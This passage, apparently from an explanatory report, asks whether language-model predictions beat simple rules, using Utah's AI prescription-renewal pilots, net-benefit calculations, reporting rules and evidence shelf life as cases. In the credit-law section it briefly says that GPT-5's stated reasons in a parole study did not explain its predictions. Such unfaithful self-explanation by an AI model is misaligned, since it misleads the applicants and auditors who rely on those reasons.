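| School essays (criteria) | GPT-4o | .119 | .155 |
| Harmful chatbot replies (criteria) | GPT-4.1 | .098 | .235 |
| Biology answers (list of items) | GPT-4.1 | .120 | .144 |
| Biology answers (list of items) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | .263 | .155 |
| DNA-ordering tasks (list of items) | GPT-4.1 | .038 | .086 |

Criteria decomposition had a higher error than the single prompt for all five models on both kinds of work where Dev and colleagues tried it. The list of items helped three smaller models on the biology answers, though there were only 48 answers and the error ranges overlap. The researchers suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

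Dev and colleagues fitted the criteria weights to 85 examples written by a language model, and they suspect the weights did not suit real essays. They did not compare these weights with equal weights. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the models they used are now old.

The choice of outcome probably matters more. The experts gave each school essay one overall score from 1 to 6, so a model that reads the whole essay and gives one score is copying their procedure. Similarly, a single sentence can make a reply harmful, and a weighted sum of criteria would dilute its effect. A judge predicting whether a borrower will repay has no similar advantage, because no expert's overall impression decides the outcome.

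## What evidence should a claim for deployment rest on?

Companies now offer AI systems that make decisions about individual patients, and their main evidence is often that doctors agree with the system. Agreement is a weak standard, because expert judgment is often no better than a simple formula. It also doesn't show whether a simpler rule would agree with the doctors just as often.

### What Utah's prescription pilots measure

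Utah lets companies test AI in ways that its licensing rules would otherwise forbid. In a pilot that began around the start of 2026, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Each renewal depends on a prediction that the patient can safely continue the drug.

Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

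In the pilot's three stages, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The benchmarks are mainly the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. The last stage adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of the benchmarks compares the system with a simple rule, although the proposal describes one. According to the proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions by asking a standard set of questions, or without contacting the patient at all.

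Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewers agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, and the reviewers judged 31% of the referrals they assessed on clinical grounds to be overly cautious.

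These figures allow a rough comparison with the simplest rule, renewing everything. In 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and reviewers would agree with about 655. It would refer the other 280, and reviewers would agree with about 193 of those if their view of the clinical referrals holds for all 280. The AI would therefore match the reviewers on about 85% of requests. Renewing everything would match them on about 74%, which is the same 655 plus the 87 referred requests that reviewers would have renewed. The AI therefore does about 11 points better than a rule that nobody would use, and its advantage over a form with the standard questions would probably be smaller.

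The company also reports that either the first or a second reviewer approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second reviewer saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate from 91%.

Utah set numerical targets for another company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first target allows at most four disagreements, so a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would meet it about one time in eight.

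Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further, because its AI issues new prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. The system can choose only from approved skin treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. With so few options, always recommending the most common treatment might also get high agreement, so the 96% figure is hard to interpret without that baseline.

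Small reviews can also miss rare harms. If a system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500, a review of 250 patients has a 61% chance of including no such mistakes. Reviewing 1,250 patients lowers that chance to 8%.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was safe because a physician was still reviewing every decision, and it invited the board to examine agreement rates and referrals. After about three months, a status update on the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but acknowledged that the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Most outcome measures will come in later stages, which is reasonable for a cautious trial as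 long as nobody treats the early agreement rates as proof that the system helps patients.

Other claims compare one AI system with another. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports that DR. INFO, an assistant that searches medical literature for doctors, scored 0.68 on the hard part of a benchmark of health conversations. GPT-5, without the same search tools, scored 0.40 to 0.46. The paper's pilot study asked physicians how useful they found the assistant. These results could help a hospital choose between assistants, but they don't show that patients do better when their doctors use one.

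The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) finds that most studies of medical AI agents rely on public datasets, past records, simulations or limited expert evaluation.

### What a sufficient claim contains

An organisation should first ask how the language model compares with the best simple rule on the organisation's own cases, rather than rely on published accuracy figures. The comparison should also include the rule already in use, even if it is a poor one, because the model would replace it.

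The test cases should be more recent than the cases used to fit the formula or choose the prompt. Ordinary cross-validation mixes old and new cases, so it can hide a change in treatments or patients. For a language model, the outcomes should also have occurred after its training.

If a system's probabilities will guide decisions, it should be tested on whether those probabilities are accurate as well as on how well it ranks people. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) discusses models that estimate risk by simulating a patient's future many times. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a return to hospital, the model reports a 60% risk, but the rate among real patients may differ. The article recommends calibration tests, tests on different populations, and checks on whether a model relies on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes. *Auto-MD-bench*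 (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that the main accuracy score is not enough to judge medical models built by AI agents.

Estimating error rates by group takes much more data than estimating overall accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 patients, 120 of whom have the outcome, and 12 of those belong to a minority group. If the system misses three of the 12, the true miss rate for that group could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Supporting a claim that the system works equally well for everyone would take several thousand patients, or a test that deliberately includes more people from small groups.

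The claim should also include the full cost per case. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician. The price to the patient doesn't show what the physicians' reviews cost, and a form with fixed questions might be even cheaper.

### Net benefit for 1,000 patients

Accuracy weights all errors equally, although hospitals rarely consider them equally serious. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, counts the people a method correctly selects for help and subtracts a penalty for each person it selects unnecessarily. The penalty depends on the lowest risk at which help is worthwhile.

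Suppose a hospital can send a nurse to visit patients after they go home, and considers a visit worthwhile if the risk of a serious relapse is at least 10%. The hospital is then willing to make up to nine unneeded visits for each needed one, so the penalty for an unneeded visit is one ninth of the benefit of a needed one. In general, for a risk threshold t, this fraction is t ÷ (1 − t).

Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 120 will relapse. The language model ranks patients by risk better than the bedside score does, but it overstates their risk until the hospital recalibrates it on earlier patients.

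| Method | Visits | Needed | Unneeded | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit everybody | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 22 |
| Bedside score | 300 | 84 | 216 | 60 |
| Language model, raw | 680 | 113 | 567 | 50 |
| Language model, recalibrated | 315 | 90 | 225 | 65 |

The bedside score has a net benefit of 84 − 216 ÷ 9 = 60. The raw language model finds 29 more of the patients who will relapse, but its net benefit is only 50 because it also sends nurses to 351 more people who don't need them. Recalibration raises the model's net benefit to 65.

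The gain of 5 over the bedside score is worth as much as finding five more patients who will relapse with no extra unneeded visits, or avoiding 45 unneeded visits. The threshold accounts for the cost of the visits but not of running the model. If the model costs $1 more per patient than the score, the hospital pays $200 for each unit of gain. The recalibrated model found only six more patients than the score did, which could easily be due to chance.

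A different threshold could reverse the ranking of the methods. If nurses were scarce and visited only patients with a risk of at least 25%, each unneeded visit would subtract a third of the benefit of a needed one, and every method would select fewer people. Researchers therefore plot net benefit across the range of thresholds a hospital might reasonably choose. The calculation also assumes that visits help, which only a trial can establish.

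### What guidance and law require

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models in medicine, researchers should refer to existing models and explain how they measured performance, including calibration and clinical usefulness. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, extends the approach to language models and includes details such as the exact model and version. Both are reporting guidelines, and neither requires a comparison with a simple rule. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot and net benefit alongside AUROC, which is more than many studies report.

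The EU's AI Act doesn't require a developer to show that a system beats a simple formula, and the law is mostly concerned with other protections. The Act classes many systems for hiring, credit, education and policing as high-risk, and requires their developers to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, report it, and allow human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these obligations from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, but under most of them a person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

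American credit law distinguishes formulas from holistic judgment. Regulation B lets a lender use age as a predictor in a scoring system if the system is based on data from past applicants, passes accepted statistical tests and is periodically revalidated. Any other method counts as "judgmental", and its use of age is more tightly restricted. A zero-shot language model would probably count as judgmental, because nobody fitted it to the outcomes of past applicants. Lenders must also give rejected applicants the main reasons, which is difficult if a model's stated reasons don't explain its predictions, as happened with GPT-5 in the parole study. Even with these requirements, the lender doesn't have to test a simpler rule.

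The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm and from implying that the state endorses its product. But a state can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

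### How long a comparison stays valid

In November 2026, Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford published a test of 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models. Most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication, according to *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026). For example, the newest models have nearly stopped inventing references. Widely cited findings may fade faster than others because a striking weakness attracts both citations and developers' attention.

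Many studies compare language models that are already old by the time of publication. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covered 1,845 such publications, and the typical model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. Of the studies published in 2026, 69% tested models at least a year old. In 2024, the typical model was 226 days old in preprints and 504 days old in journal articles. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, includes a study published about eight months after testing.

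A hospital that rejected language models because of GPT-4's poor results should therefore test newer ones. Favourable results can also stop being useful, because the provider may withdraw the tested model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that, in August 2026, researchers could no longer query ten of the 15 models it named.

Some findings should stay valid longer than others. Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that rankings of obsolete models matter little, but that a failure shared by several of them may reveal a basic limit of the technology. Findings about limits that come from the data, such as facts missing from a table, should stay valid longest.

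An organisation can keep its evidence current by saving the test cases, the prompt and the simple rule's predictions, and rerunning the comparison whenever the provider changes the model. It should add recent cases each time, because repeated tuning on the same ones would make the model look better than it is. The rule needs rechecking too, since its accuracy can fall as patients and treatments change.

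### Reasons to choose between equally accurate methods

If a language model and a point score are equally accurate, the point score is usually the better choice for decisions about people's rights. A prisoner, for example, can see how many points each fact is worth and show that a wrong entry changed the total. A language model can produce a more detailed explanation, but the prisoner would have to rerun the model to check whether correcting one fact would change the estimate.

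Auditors face the same difficulty. Doctronic's promised log of every decision point will help investigators trace what happened, but they will need the same model to rerun a decision. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) consider closed models generally ill-suited to reliable scientific work. An organisation can avoid the problem of withdrawal by using a model it can download and keep, though that model may be less accurate than the best closed ones.

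Simple rules and language models are closer in how well they resist gaming. People may change their answers to suit a published score, and a patient who wants a renewal can deny side effects on a form as easily as to a chatbot. Scores that use official records, such as past convictions, are harder to manipulate. People can also manipulate a chatbot through conversation. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses, though the state judged that the system's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

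One argument for using a language model, or at least a human judge, is that people distrust formulas. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a formula make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a person. Staff who ignore an accurate rule get no benefit from it. But staff could also trust a fluent system more than its accuracy justifies, so an organisation should test how its staff use the predictions as well as how accurate the predictions are.

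The case for using a language model is strongest where there is no working alternative. Utah says up to 500,000 of its residents lack adequate mental health care. For someone whose prescription would otherwise run out, the relevant comparison is with a missed dose, and a system that is available all day in several languages could help even if it is less accurate than a doctor. A lack of labelled cases is a weaker argument for using a model, because an expert can still write an equal-weighted checklist without them.

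### When not to predict

Sometimes helping everyone is better than predicting who needs help. Suppose the hospital replaced its nurse visits with a phone call so cheap that a 1% risk of relapse justified it. Calling all 1,000 patients would have a net benefit of 120 − 880 ÷ 99, or about 111. Perfect predictions would have a net benefit of 120, so no model could add more than 9.

Individual predictions may also add little when people's circumstances drive the outcome. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. The system ranked pupils accurately, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They argue that choosing whom to help by school and district alone could work as well as using individual risk scores.

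A more basic objection is that even accurate predictions can be unfair to the person. Rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol, so an accurate prediction of rearrest can reproduce the pattern of policing. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, however accurate they are. Supporters of prediction can reply that parole boards will go on judging risk with or without a formula, and that their unaided judgments have a poor record. That reply is strong where someone has to decide, as in parole, but much weaker where an institution could offer the same help to everyone.
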